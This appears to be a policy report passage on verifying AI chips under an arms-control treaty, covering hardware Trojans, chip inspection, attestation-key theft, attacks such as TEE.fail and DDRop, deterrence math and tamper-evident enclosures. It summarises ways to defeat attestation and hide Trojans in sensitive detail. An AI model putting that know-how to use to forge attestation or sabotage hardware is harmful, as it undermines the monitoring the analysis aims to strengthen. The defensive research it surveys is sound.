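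## Can a state trust a chip its rival designed or made?

A hidden circuit in an AI chip could defeat two honest guarantee processors and every signing device behind them. Both states therefore need to know what is inside the chip. A circuit in an American-designed chip could spy on China or shut down its data centre, and one in a Huawei chip could give the United States false hashes. Such a circuit is hard to find because an AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and passes through many companies.

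### From the first design to the loaded key

A hostile party could interfere at almost any stage of production:

- Logic design: engineers describe the chip's circuits in a programming language. A designer could include a hidden function.
- Licensed blocks: designers buy some circuits ready-made, and a supplier could hide a function in one of them. Flashbots gives the memory controller as an example of a block that designers often license. Weights pass through it on their way to the hashing circuit, so an altered controller could spoil the hash.
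- Design software: programs translate the engineers' code into logic gates and then into a layout, a detailed drawing of every layer of the chip. An altered program could add a circuit that appears nowhere in the code. The two largest suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American.
- Masks: these patterned plates carry the layout into the factory's printing machines. Anyone who can change the layout file or the masks can change the chip after its designer has approved it.
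- Fabrication: the factory could print different shapes or treat the silicon differently.
- Packaging and testing: a packaging company could enclose an extra component with the chip, and a dishonest tester could pass chips that should fail.
- Key loading: somebody could copy the chip's identity key, which leaves nothing for an inspector to find.

Manufacturers test that every chip does what it should, but these tests don't establish that it does nothing else. If a hardware Trojan activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

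### Dishonest factories and dishonest designers

A dishonest factory is an easier problem than a dishonest designer, because inspectors can compare the chip with the designer's honest layout. Designers can also remove weak points from the layout before sending it to the factory, but some may remain. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams with 23 chip designers tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometre chip while three attackers looked for ways in. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

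A dishonest designer can put a Trojan in the layout itself. Comparing the chips with the layout or with one another will not reveal it, because they all contain the same circuit. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of chip inspection, assumes that the original layout is harmless, but rivals negotiating a treaty cannot assume this.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the danger of collusion on a scale from 0 to 10. A designer, an integrator (who combines the circuit blocks) and a manufacturer working together score 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores rank the threats but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer more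 dangerous than the manufacturer because a designer knows which inputs are rare enough to escape testing, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra circuits into a finished layout. If Huawei designed a chip and a Chinese factory made it, the United States would have to consider the worst case on this scale.

To trust a rival's design, the verifier would have to establish that the chip matches the layout, that the layout matches the engineers' code, and that the code contains no backdoor. To check the layout against the code, engineers can reconstruct a circuit from images of the chip, as companies already do in patent disputes. They could also run the design software again and compare the results, but Baker and colleagues point out that the software may produce a different layout each time, and that running it for one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. They list matching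 a scanned chip to its code as an open research problem.

The third check is done by reading the code or proving mathematically that it has certain properties. Both are much easier for a small security circuit than for a whole AI chip. A backdoor may look like an honest mistake, so finding one would not necessarily show that the designer had cheated.

A dishonest designer could also lie about the chip's speed. If Huawei declared a chip to be half as fast as it really was, China could account for all of the chip's declared capacity while keeping half of its real capacity for forbidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with familiar ones to estimate their speed. For a precise figure, inspectors could work out from a scan how many operations the chip does per clock cycle, then measure the clock speed separately.

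### What can a microscope find?

The most thorough inspection destroys the chip. In a process called delayering, technicians remove its layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for destructive and similarly thorough examinations at days to weeks per device.

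Some alterations barely show up in such images. To make transistors, a factory adds traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a Trojan that changed only the dopants, leaving every wire in place, could make a random number generator predictable while it still passed its built-in test. This matters for a treaty because a chip that creates its own signing key relies on such a generator.

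Other researchers showed a year later that an electron microscope can reveal dopants, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) called doing so across the whole of a large modern chip extremely difficult in practice. High-quality images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer.

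Puschner and colleagues tested a cheaper method on four real chips. Engineers build most digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made units that each do a simple logical operation. A red team made ten changes to each chip's design file, so that the file and the chip differed as they would if a factory had altered the chip. For each chip, four changes simulated added cells and six simulated replaced cells. In all, the red team changed 40 cells out of 3.4 million.

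A "blue team" then removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer, and used software to compare the images with the file. It found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the newest chip, which had the smallest features. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, said in Ruhr University Bochum's *detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find the missed changes.

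*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the replaced cells without machine learning. The software locates the vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright spots in the images, and checks whether their pattern fits a different type of cell better. The table compares the two methods on the replaced cells.

| Chip generation | Cells on the chip | Imaging time | Found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
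|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect score is limited evidence that the method would catch a careful attacker, because the red team picked its replacements at random. To find out what such an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues compared the standard cells available for each chip and found pairs that have different functions but look identical or nearly identical from the back. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each. In most of the closest pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Better microscopes of the same type would not distinguish the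 identical pairs, because the difference does not appear in that kind of image.

Dorschel and colleagues tested how much damage this could do by altering the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor, though they did not manufacture the altered version. Swapping at most three cells removed the barrier between ordinary and privileged programs. On a real chip, this could let a program get around secure boot or read secret keys. The result weakens the argument that a manufacturer has to add conspicuous circuits to sabotage a chip. However, this Trojan was always active, so anyone who tested the barrier would notice that it was missing. A version that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more swaps.

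An honest designer can prevent this particular attack by leaving out look-alike cells. Omitting the nine such cell types from the 28-nanometre processor increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A factory could still swap cells, but the replacements would look different from the originals. A treaty could require every monitored chip to avoid look-alike cells, and the verifier could check the layout file for them. The requirement would not stop a factory from changing dopants, which Dorschel and colleagues left out of their study. They write that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control of the factory.

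AI chips are also far larger and newer than the chips in these tests. The blue team photographed slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip, whereas an H100 covers 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph one layer of an H100. If the number of false alarms per square millimetre stayed the same, the 2023 software would raise about 300,000 of them. The H100's smaller features would also require more detailed images, and Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to be more common in newer generations of chips.

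To speed this up, Baker and colleagues suggest using microscopes with several beams, examining many chips at once, or taking each layer from a different copy of the chip. They also suggest scanning only the security module, which might take days instead of years. That would be enough to check the circuit that guards the signing key, but it would miss a Trojan in the memory controller.

### Inspection without destroying the chip

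Methods that leave the chip intact could cover every chip in a batch, but they reveal less detail. The most detailed one uses X-rays from a machine the size of a building. Flashbots prefers a technique that shines infrared light through the back of the chip and shows roughly how densely the transistors fill each area, but not the wiring. It also needs the back of the chip exposed, which rules out some tamper-evident coatings.

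Another option is to measure a chip's power use. Thummala and colleagues train software on the power use of untampered microcontrollers (small, simple processors) and flag any device whose power use differs. They propose this as a quick way to choose which devices to inspect more closely. The training requires genuine devices, so if a dishonest designer had put the same Trojan in every chip, the software would classify the Trojan's power use as normal.

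Small Trojans are hard to detect with any of these methods. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, power measurements and similar tests can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a ten-thousandth the size of the whole design. On an H100, that would be eight million transistors. Flashbots estimates that a circuit for recognising one 64-bit number needs only a little over 400 transistors. Flashbots hopes that engineers can design chips in which a working Trojan would have to be large enough for infrared light to reveal, but nobody has yet proved how large such a Trojan would have to be.

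Adding a Trojan detector to the chip itself would not settle the matter, because a dishonest factory could alter the detector too.

### How many chips would inspectors have to destroy?

Since delayering destroys the chip, the chips that go into service are always ones that nobody has examined this way. The verifier has to judge them from a random sample, and the formula for random checks of log records applies here too. If a share *f* of a large batch contains an alteration and inspectors destroy *n* chips, they will find at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, provided that the scan always recognises the alteration. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to destroy for a 95% chance of success with a batch of 100,000. (The last two rows allow for the sample using up a noticeable part of the batch, which the formula ignores.)

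| Altered chips in the batch | Chips to destroy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 3,819 | 77 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The second row gives the number of chips needed for the forbidden training run in the earlier example. To do that run on chips with a circuit that falsified their logs, China would have to alter at least 3,819 of them, and a verifier who destroyed a sample of 77 chips would probably catch it. Sampling therefore suits a verifier looking for large-scale cheating.

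Destroying a sample of chips to inspect them gives much less protection to a host state that fears spying. One altered chip might be enough to leak part of a model, and destroying 300 chips would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. Flashbots suggests assigning chips to buyers at random after inspection, so that a manufacturer could not send an altered chip to a chosen customer. That would make one data centre harder to target but would not help a state that bought the whole batch.

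If dust or blurred images cause the scan to miss the alteration on half of the altered chips, the chance of finding it on any one sampled chip falls from *f* to *f*/2. With 1,000 altered chips in the batch, the inspectors would then need to destroy about 600 chips instead of 300. They can make up for random errors like these with a larger sample.

Inspecting more chips does not help if the scan cannot show the alteration. If the factory altered chips only by swapping one look-alike cell for another, inspectors would not detect it even if they scanned all 100,000 chips. They would also miss a Trojan in the designer's own layout if they only checked that the chips matched that layout. A report that 300 chips passed inspection would be accurate, but it would not be evidence against either kind of Trojan.

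### Open-source roots of trust

Two projects already publish the kind of design Shavit recommends, one that both states could examine for backdoors. OpenTitan, which Google launched with several partners in 2019, is a design for a separate security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a block that chipmakers build into larger processors.

But these designs are only partly open. Flashbots explains that OpenTitan's developers publish the logic but keep the layout private, because it would reveal some details of advanced manufacturing processes that factories treat as trade secrets. The most advanced process with public details was 130 nanometres, more than twenty years behind the leading factories. Outsiders can therefore study OpenTitan's logic but cannot check that a chip matches it. This matters more because OpenTitan uses Ibex, the same processor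 design that Dorschel and colleagues altered.

Flashbots suggests letting a committee see the confidential files and confirm that images of a chip match the published logic. One honest member would be enough to expose a false match, so a treaty could give each state a seat. The factory would have to agree to show its secrets to a rival state's experts. Baker and colleagues think this might give away less than it seems to, since spies have reportedly already stolen much of the design of leading AI chips.

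Baker and colleagues also warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. A chip might contain a perfect copy of Caliptra that answers every attestation request, while a hidden circuit controls which firmware starts. An inspector who examined only the Caliptra block, which is small enough to check, would find nothing wrong. To rule out a decoy, inspectors would have to trace the block's connections into the rest of the chip and confirm that the chip cannot start any other way, but the rest of the chip is too large for them to check.

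Even a genuine, properly connected root of trust attests only to the firmware, so it could help a great deal with authenticity but much less with binding.

### Supervised factories and neutral inspectors

Both states could watch the factory make the chips instead of searching finished chips for alterations. Aarne and Petrie propose making their small guarantee processor on factory machines locked to produce only the agreed design. A representative of an international body would have to authorise any change. The body would also watch through security cameras and give researchers randomly chosen devices to attack.

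An attacker would then have to alter several machines without the overseers noticing, rig the random selection so that the altered chips went to a testing facility they controlled, and hope that final imaging missed the change. Each requirement makes the attack less likely to succeed, although imaging would offer less protection against a change that no scan can see.

Supervision guards against a dishonest factory but not a dishonest designer, because the locked machines would print any Trojan in the agreed design. It also requires trust in the software that locks the machines, and it cannot protect against tampering in chips already in data centres.

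Governments struggle to check chip production even at friendly companies. The US Department of Defense bases its chip-security strategy on working with leading commercial manufacturers to measure and standardise the protections they already use, according to a 2022 congressional statement in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*. The department can also restrict some purchases to factories it has approved, but the United States and China have no shared list of approved factories.

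*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks from design through to manufacturing and concludes that no single countermeasure is enough. It recommends combining several and checking more important chips more thoroughly. Neutral authorities would do the checking, and manufacturers would share production data in ways that protect their trade secrets. The aim is to let rivals measure how far they can trust a chip.

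A treaty might require the strictest checks for the chips that hold signing keys. They are small, and a factory could make them with an older process that is easier to inspect. AI chips would probably get less thorough checks because of their size, so an attacker could put a Trojan there instead.

A neutral authority would also need a way to prove its findings. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the Flashbots forum, points out that a destroyed chip can no longer prove its identity. An inspector could open a doctored chip and claim that it came from the batch, and the manufacturer might be unable to show otherwise. The notes suggest marking the hardware or doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount. In a treaty, engineers from both states could have the chip prove its identity by signing a fresh random number, then keep the chip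 in sight until the microscope analysis was complete.

The workshop also considered adding a few deliberately altered chips to the sample to catch careless inspectors. The manufacturer would have to make these chips, which would give it practice at making Trojans and an excuse if someone found a real one.

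## Can a state trust a chip its rival holds?

Even if an AI chip's designer and factory are honest, the host state keeps the chip in its own buildings for years, and an inspector may see it once or never.

The host state can attack a chip for as long as it likes, whereas a thief in a cloud company's data centre might have only a few minutes with a server. The state can buy extra chips of the same model to practise on, ruin as many as it needs to, and then use only the methods that work. It also controls the power supply, the cables, the temperature and everything plugged in beside the chip. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) describes an attack device that fits in a 17-inch briefcase, so that someone could smuggle it into a data centre. An operator attacking its own servers can use a bigger device because it doesn't need to hide it.

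Bellemare mentions SpaceTEE, a design that puts a security module on a small satellite, where attackers cannot reach it. That might protect a signing key, but the AI chips that compute the hashes would still be in the host state's building.

### What can a state do with a stolen key?

A verifier in another country receives only numbers, so it cannot tell which device produced a signature. In the toy example, the signature on the hash 9 is 15 whether an AI chip or a laptop does the calculation. Sending a new random number with each request does not help, because anyone with the key can sign that number too.

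A stolen key also defeats safeguards that depend on the chip's signed reports. If the chip's counter shows 1,204 workload certificates and the host state wants to hide one, the state can use the key to sign a false reading of 1,203.

These forgeries work best when nobody inspects the chip itself. If the chip stores its hashes in its own memory, as in one version of Shavit's scheme, an inspector who reads that memory will see that the genuine hashes conflict with the forged log. To avoid detection, the host state would have to alter the chip as well.

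The damage depends on how many chips use the same key. The forbidden training run in the earlier example needs 3,819 chips. If each has its own key and the verifier has registered all the public keys, the host state must extract 3,819 keys. If every chip has the same key, the host state needs to extract it only once, and could do so from a spare chip that never enters a monitored data centre. Revoking a shared key would also make every chip's records worthless, rather than just one chip's.

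Secret Network, a blockchain, gave the same master key to all the computers that checked its transactions. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could obtain the key through one of those computers and read everything the network was meant to keep secret.

A unique key can be almost as dangerous as a shared one if nobody checks which chip is signing. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a key from an Intel processor and could then sign forged reports on any processor. A register of chips would limit such forgery, because the verifier would notice thousands of records signed with one chip's key.

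Unique keys offer less protection if extraction is quick. Goodin reports that the attack by Chuang and colleagues takes three minutes. At that speed, one technician could attack 3,819 chips in about 191 hours. However, the attack extracted keys from Intel's server processors, not from AI chips.

### What have researchers broken?

The main confidential computing products for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's system for AI chips, which also needs a compatible Intel or AMD processor. Researchers once thought that physical attacks on such products needed expensive laboratories. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, then did the job for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. The main public attacks since 2024 are:

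- BadRAM (2024): researchers faked AMD's attestation reports with equipment costing less than $10, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD released firmware fixes and recommended better physical security, as AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains.
- WireTap and Battering RAM (2025): two teams defeated both secrecy and attestation on servers with an older type of memory. Their devices cost $50 to $1,000, according to the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025). Intel said that such attacks were out of scope, meaning that its products do not claim to prevent them.
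- TEE.fail (2025): for under $1,000, Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors and signing keys from software protected by AMD's system. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running jobs with no protection. Intel's position did not change, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD planned no fix, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk.
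- AMD's security processor (2025): researchers with physical access found flaws that might let an attacker run their own code on the part of the chip that handles attestation. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* puts this outside what the product promises, but the company released fixes anyway.
- AMD's root secret (2026): *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret behind the attestation keys of first-generation SEV-SNP processors. The attack used only software, so it needed no special equipment.
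- Mior (2026): another software-only attack on SEV-SNP let researchers read and change protected memory and forge valid attestation reports, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026).
- DDRop (2026): with $159 of parts, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, made software of their choice pass Intel's attestation as if it were a trusted program. The attack also affects AMD's system. They told both companies before publishing, and they have released the designs for the device.

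DDRop is the attack closest to what a host state cheating on a treaty would want, which is to run one program while attesting to another. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones had only read data.

Small academic teams did most of this work on small budgets, so an intelligence agency could presumably do more. But Intel and AMD did not design these products to withstand attacks by someone with physical access, and a chip designed for a treaty might hold up better. Some smartphone processors aim to resist physical attacks, but Bellemare notes that researchers have broken those too.

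### What do the vendors promise?

AMD's system relies on whoever has the hardware not to attack it physically, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the technology. The guide presents the recent attacks as confirmation that AMD was right to exclude physical attacks from its security promises, but adds that AMD has begun to narrow the exclusion. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD likewise rules out a fix for an attack that requires access to the motherboard.

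NVIDIA promises more protection, but Nertney and Mandakolathur say that its system covers only "basic" physical attacks, not "sophisticated" ones. One of its goals is to stop devices attached to a server's memory connections from leaking data or code. But the Intel or AMD processor protects that memory, and TEE.fail got in by attacking that protection. Goodin also found that NVIDIA and many of the companies using these products had made confusing or wrong public claims about physical security.

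For ordinary customers, the exclusions can be reasonable. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an attacker must reach a machine to attach a device to it, so a well-guarded data centre offers real protection. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers confirm where a server is, or accept only processors known to be in secure places. Both remedies rely on the building's owner. Under a treaty, the verifier may know exactly where the chips are, but the suspect owns or controls the building. Goodin raises the possibility that a government could order a cloud company to attack its own servers, and the host state could give that order.

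A host state with a stolen Intel attestation key could also forge certificates from the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues. They exclude physical attacks such as swapping one AI chip for another.

Better protection would require new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a software update cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to customers' costs. AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to the back of its silicon (Amir, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, 2026). This could make the chip harder to probe, but would not by itself stop an attack through the server's memory. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around on-chip verification until research makes substantial progress, and warn that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced.

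### Is it enough to catch a cheat?

A treaty may only need to make tampering detectable, not impossible. If the host state openly broke into its chips, the verifier would know not to trust them and could respond. The host state gains from secret cheating only if the verifier still believes it is complying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore argues for tamper-evident hardware over fully tamper-proof hardware. Tamper-evident hardware supports the kind of assurance that nuclear inspections provide.

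The covert adversary in Shavit's scheme is based on the same idea. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced this model in 2007. Cryptographers had usually planned either for someone who follows the rules while trying to learn secrets, or for someone who will cheat even if caught. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught.

In Aumann and Lindell's model, a system has a deterrence factor ε if it catches any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. How large ε must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that a host state gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if the verifier catches it. Cheating does not pay if

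(1 − ε)*G* < ε*L*, or equivalently ε > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a host state would lose three times as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating successfully, any detection rate above 25% is enough to deter it. The 90% rate in Shavit's example would deter the state unless it stood to gain more than nine times what it could lose.

This calculation assumes that a cheat who is caught gains nothing. Aumann and Lindell also consider a weaker version in which the cheat keeps what it has learned. This version could apply to a forbidden training run, because the host state might keep the model. The condition then becomes *G* < ε*L*. With the same stakes as before, the detection rate would have to exceed 33%. If the model were worth more to the host state than any penalty, even certain detection would not deter it.

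Deterrence also depends on what the host state believes. The host state could practise on spare chips and have its own experts inspect them to find out which kinds of tampering are hard to notice. The verifier might think ε was 90% when the host state had good reason to think it was close to zero.

Aumann and Lindell's model also requires that no honest party is ever accused of cheating. Inspectors cannot guarantee this, because a careless repair may leave the same marks as an attack.

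### What if inspectors miss some of the tampering?

Shavit's formula assumes that an inspection always recognises a chip that gives the run away. The calculation below drops this assumption. (It is an extension made here, not one that appears in Shavit's paper.)

Suppose that the host state tampers with *M* of its *C* chips, and that an inspector who examines a tampered chip notices the tampering with probability *d*. A random inspection then exposes the host state with probability *dM*/*C*. To catch it with probability *p*, the verifier needs *s* inspections, where

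*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *dM*/*C*)

In the earlier example, the host state has 100,000 chips and tampers with the 3,819 it needs for a 30-day run. The verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the host that month.

| Chance that an inspector notices tampering | Inspections needed that month |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 20% | 301 |
| 10% | 602 |
| 1% | About 6,030 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

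The first figure is slightly below the 63 inspections in the original example because a tampered chip is incriminating even if it never took a snapshot. The number of inspections then rises roughly in proportion to 1/*d*.

Even 602 inspections a month may be feasible. The verifier would examine about 7,300 chips a year, which would take seven or eight inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips each per year. False alarms could be a bigger problem, because inspectors who wrongly suspected 1% of the untouched chips they examined would raise about six a month.

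The 1/*d* rule holds only while the verifier samples a small share of the chips. It fails when the host state tampers with very few of them, as it could if all the chips shared a key. If the host state extracted that key from one registered chip, and inspectors noticed such tampering half the time, examining all 100,000 chips once would give them only a 50% chance of catching it. They would have no chance if the host state used an unregistered spare chip instead.

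The verifier must also use the right value of *d*. If inspectors always recognise nine methods of tampering and never recognise a tenth, their average success rate across the ten methods is 90%, but a well-prepared host state will choose the tenth, so the bottom row of the table applies.

TEE.fail suggests that some attacks leave no visible damage on the chip, though Shavit expects most to do so. The attack device attaches to the server's memory, not to the processor, and Goodin reports that the attacker can disconnect it once the attack is over. An inspector would therefore probably find no damage to the processor. The verifier would need other evidence that someone had opened the server, such as a broken seal or a damaged enclosure.

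## Which tamper-evident designs have been proposed?

An enclosure has to surround the server's memory and wiring as well as the chip to record an attack like TEE.fail. The most detailed design of this kind, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a single secure enclosure around each AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor described earlier.

David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, originally imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules without outside supervision. Their software would have no bugs and nobody could break into the hardware, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats this as out of reach for early versions, since nobody could justify so much trust in a device before it had seen wide use. The revised proposal accepts inspections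 and the register of chips they require.

### How FlexHEG would monitor a chip

In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor can read. Petrie and Aarne call this component an interlock. It could be part of the AI chip, a separate chip beside it, or a replacement for the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. They favour replacing the network card because other companies could make the new card and fit it to existing servers, as Amazon already does with some NVIDIA systems. But traffic between chips in the same rack would bypass the card, because it travels over separate, faster links.

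Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list, creates an encryption key for the job, and sends that key only to the declared recipients. A chip outside the group would receive only scrambled data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, about 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips, and about 11% for all traffic to memory.

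The guarantee processor could also help with binding, which shared signing cannot provide. Suppose a hidden circuit runs the weights 12, 50, 33 and 8 but shows the guarantee processor the harmless weights 10, 20, 30 and 40. The chip multiplies each weight by the matching number in the input 1, 2, 0, 1 and adds the results, so the real weights give 12 + 100 + 0 + 8 = 120. A guarantee processor that repeats the calculation with the weights it has read will get 10 + 40 + 0 + 40 = 90 and detect that this does not match the 120 leaving the chip.

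The guarantee processor would repeat only random portions of the work, but Petrie and Aarne would still like it to be as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, NVIDIA's successor to the H100. They leave open how hard it would be to deceive a guarantee processor that receives true network traffic but false readings from memory.

To count a job's operations across many chips, the guarantee processors would pass along an itemised list of each chip's operations ("A: 2,000; B: 1,000") and update each entry. A running total could count the same work twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, adding B's reported 3,000 to A's own 2,000 would give 5,000 instead of 3,000. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. A log describing every operation would be much larger, growing by about a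 gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips, so the processors would have to summarise it as they went.

### Who sets the rules?

In the simplest version, the guarantee processor only signs a statement about a job, for example that training a model took fewer than a set number of operations, and the chip's owner decides whether to show the statement to anyone. In the stricter version, the processor refuses to run jobs that break a rule.

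Petrie and Aarne suggest that the number of states that must sign a firmware update could depend on what the update changes. A new version of the whole system might need a large majority, while changing one setting within an agreed range might need a smaller one. An update could also change who approves later updates.

If the rules are binding, owners need a reason to install stricter ones. The chip could require a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest firmware version it may run. The licence could arrive through a data diode, a one-way link, so that no data could leak out through it. Verification does not need forced updates, because each signed statement identifies the firmware that produced it and the verifier can disregard statements from an outdated version.

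A chip whose firmware expired could fall back on permanent basic rules, such as running only in small clusters, instead of locking. This would protect the owner from states that refused to sign new firmware. However, if the permanent rules contained a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

### Why evidence may be enough for verification

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification but not for enforcement. Verification checks past activity, so a statement about last month's jobs is useful if nobody could have tampered with many devices that month without leaving traces. Enforcement has to limit what the host state can do in the future. A state that decides to leave the treaty no longer minds leaving traces, so it can break open the enclosures, remove the guarantee processors and keep using the chips. To prevent that, tampering has to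 disable a chip before the state can remove the restrictions on it.

Tamper evidence also does little to protect secrets. The owner may learn from it that someone has copied a model, but only after the theft, and a thief may need to compromise only one device.

If chips enforced the agreement's rules, a state that found a flaw could free all its own chips at once while its rivals' chips stayed restricted, and it could refuse to sign an update that released them. Under an agreement based only on verification, the rivals could respond as soon as they noticed the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a verification-only agreement to be more stable, provided that verification is enough to address the risks that led to it.

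### What FlexHEG still lacks

Heat is a basic problem because an enclosure that blocks tools may also trap heat, and a Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts. Air cooling needs openings, which designers might fill with metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to another loop outside. Heat could also escape through the enclosure wall. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that 2 centimetres of copper would leave a 700-watt chip about 42°C hotter than the outside surface.

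Repairs are another problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 54 stops a day. If a quarter of those stops required someone to open an enclosure, inspectors would have to distinguish about 400 legitimate openings a month from any attacks.

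A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip. It could include spare chips, so nobody would have to open it after the first few failures. But one successful break-in would expose every chip inside.

Nobody outside a few governments knows how well the best enclosures would withstand an attack by a state. In April 2025 only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. No publicly known attack had broken any of them, though the makers publish little about their defences. This secrecy would help less under a treaty, because the states most likely to attack the devices would also know the design.

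In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an older IBM device through a flaw in its command software, without getting through its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device, a figure that matters a great deal to a state that needs 3,819 chips.

The proposed research programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years. Designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and recording and checking the computations would take about 40 more. If the result fitted easily into current servers, deployment could follow in two to four years. If chipmakers had to build it into new chips, those chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in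 frontier AI development.

Petrie and colleagues describe an early prototype that cost less than $5,000 per unit, but its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed this kind of on-chip monitoring as needing research and development. It calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how routing all of a chip's traffic through it would affect performance.

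### Seals and optical fingerprints

Seals are much simpler than FlexHEG and have a long record in arms control. With the International Atomic Energy Agency's traditional metal seal, an inspector threads a wire through the fastening on a container and locks its ends inside a small metal cap. The agency records the unique marks inside each cap beforehand. Inspectors later remove the cap and send it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the record. The agency makes the seal and keeps the record outside the host state, so to hide that it had opened the container, the host state would have to repair the seal invisibly or copy marks it is not supposed to have seen.

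The metal seal doesn't record when someone opened it. The agency also uses electronic seals, which send light around a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any interruption. These need their own power supply and signing key, and that key must also be protected.

Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos spent years trying to open and reclose seals without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. They studied more than 200 types, including expensive high-tech models, and found quick ways to defeat them with simple tools. They also found that inspectors catch more attacks when they know which signs to look for.

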